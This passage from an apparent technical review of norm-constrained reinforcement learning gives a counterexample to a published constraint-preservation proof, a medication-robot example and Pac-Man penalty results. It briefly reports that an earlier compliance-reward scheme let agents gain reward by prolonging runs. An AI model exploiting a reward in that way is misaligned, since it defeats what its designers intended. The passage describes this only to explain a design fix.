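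Exploration helps somewhat. In one run with the hazard constraint, the algorithm accepted a slightly worse policy, going from 149.71 to 149.53, and then reached the best one at 168.42. Of the ε values tested, 0.4 gave the best results under this constraint, with 42 of 100 runs finding the best policy. With enough exploration the algorithm will eventually visit a best policy, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little more than brute force. All the runtimes they report are under a fifth of a second, but they are little evidence of how fast the algorithm would be on larger models.

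### A loop that breaks the constraint

Makarova and Abbas also offer a proof that, without exploration, every policy along the way satisfies the constraint. In the preprint, they argue that the starting policy satisfies it and that step 4 keeps only actions with a high enough probability. A three-state model, not taken from their paper, shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

From s0, action a leads to the goal and action b leads to s1. The only action in s1 leads back to s0. Once the run reaches the goal, it stays there. The reward is 10 in s0 and s1, and 0 at the goal. The discount factor is 0.9, and the constraint is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9.

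1. The starting policy takes a. It reaches the goal with certainty from both s0 and s1, and it is worth 10 in s0 and 19 in s1.
2. The filter scores b by the old policy's probability in s1, which is 1, so b passes.
3. Taking b once and then returning to the old policy is worth 10 + 0.9 × 19 = 27.1, which is more than 10. The algorithm switches to b.
4. The new policy takes b every time it returns to s0. Its value is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or 100, and it never reaches the goal.

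The filter checks what would happen if the robot took b once and then went back to its old policy. But the robot switches to b permanently, so it postpones the goal on every round. The filter is sound for discounted value, because a one-step improvement in discounted value carries over to the whole policy. Probabilities of reaching a goal are not discounted, so each postponement looks harmless on its own.

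Another pass doesn't repair the policy. If the algorithm correctly recomputes the probability of reaching the goal as 0, it will accept only a in s0. But it won't switch back to a, because that would lower the value from 100 to 10, and without exploration the algorithm adopts only improvements. The paper's appendix explains how to find the states where the probability is 0 or 1, but it adds no check that would catch the loop.

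The same filter can also be too strict. Suppose the medication robot only has to get the dose taken with probability at least 0.6, and its initial policy is to hand over the medicine and call a nurse after a refusal. In the state after a refusal, dropping the matter has a score of 0, so the algorithm discards that action. But a policy that drops the matter after a refusal would still satisfy the constraint at the bedside, with probability 0.7, and would raise the value from 7.27 to 8.24. The algorithm therefore doesn't solve the stated problem, though a ward may well prefer the stricter policy it returns.

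To fix both faults, the algorithm should compute the probability from the starting state under the *changed* policy before accepting a change. It would then find 0 in the loop and reject b, and find 0.7 at the bedside and accept the change. This requires an extra calculation for each candidate action, and local optima remain possible.

The loop does not affect the reported tests, because Makarova and Abbas checked whether each final policy satisfied its formula. An engineer who uses the published steps should also check the final policy against its formula rather than rely on the proof.

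### Putting a price on violations

Other researchers enforce norms on learning agents without stit logic. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use a temporal logic for finite runs to specify when an agent violates each norm. A small automaton for each norm follows the run, and each time the agent violates the norm, the training program subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The automaton then resets to detect the next violation.

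An earlier form of the method rewarded compliance instead of penalizing violations. An agent complies with most norms whenever they don't apply to its situation, so it could collect more reward by prolonging the run. Penalizing violations avoids that incentive.

The method also covers permissions, which it treats as explicit exceptions to a prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents to play the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects food in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. One set of norms forbade eating ghosts, and another added permission to eat the blue one. Other sets required the player to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, or to stop for a turn after eating one. The table gives average results per game for the learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO).

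| Norms during training | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Failures to eat a ghost in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.64 | 0.73 | 1,498 |
| eat no ghosts | 0.005 | not required | 839 |
| eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | 1.03 | 0.04 | 909 |
| the same, and stop for a turn after eating one | 1.10 | 0.03 | 1,030 |

The norms in the third row conflict, and the agents mostly resolved the conflict as intended, by eating exactly one ghost. In the last row, failures to stop after eating a ghost averaged only 0.003 per game. The requirement to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation. A method that simply excludes non-compliant policies can't handle such obligations, because it doesn't specify what an agent should do once it has violated the norm.

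The results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. With the norms in the third row, agents trained by deep Q-learning, another common method, won only 18 per cent of games and failed to eat a ghost in time in 41 per cent. Agents trained by PPO made little use of the permission to eat blue ghosts, eating 0.73 per game compared with 1.82 without norms. This violates no norm, but it would disappoint a designer who added the permission to make the agent more effective.

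Penalties scale better than Makarova and Abbas's method. They require no model of the environment's probabilities, and they work with neural networks and, for some of the norms, with images of the game. However, someone has to find the right penalties. Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five policies for each. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy, so at that rate one set of norms would take roughly 2,500 hours on one processor core.

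A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, whereas a constraint rules out violations whatever the reward. In the medication robot's MDP, dropping the matter earns 8 and calling a nurse earns 4, so any penalty above 4 for a missed dose makes the robot call. If a busier ward raises the reward for dropping the matter to 12, a penalty of 5 no longer changes what the robot does.

If the penalty for a violation is very large, the agent may not act at all. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its highest priority is to avoid collisions and leaving always carries some risk. They therefore let a large gain in compliance with a less important norm outweigh a small loss in compliance with a more important one, so they accept some violations of the more important norm by design.

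The automaton also doesn't capture stit logic's distinction between ensuring and admitting an outcome. The ghosts in the game move at random, and the automaton records that the player ate one whether the player chased it or ran into it by accident. The training program subtracts the same penalty in both cases.

### Constraints with stronger guarantees

Some recent methods keep constraints separate from the objective and offer firmer guarantees than Makarova and Abbas do. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) covers ω-regular properties, a class of conditions on endless runs that includes every formula of linear temporal logic. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses linear programming to choose a policy. In the limit, that policy has the highest possible probability of achieving the objective while meeting every constraint within its threshold, so local optima are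 not a problem. However, this guarantee does not limit how many doses a hospital's robot will miss while it is still learning.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) work on that problem for a fragment of PCTL, and aim to keep agents safe during training too. For a machine that learns on a real ward, safety during training matters more than whether the final policy is optimal.

These methods could solve the medication robot's problem with P≥0.9(F *taken*) as the constraint, but they would not distinguish between a nurse who gives the dose unprompted and one whom the robot has called. If nurses on a ward notice nine in ten refusals by themselves, a robot that drops the matter after every refusal meets the constraint without calling anyone, because the patient gets the dose with probability 0.97.
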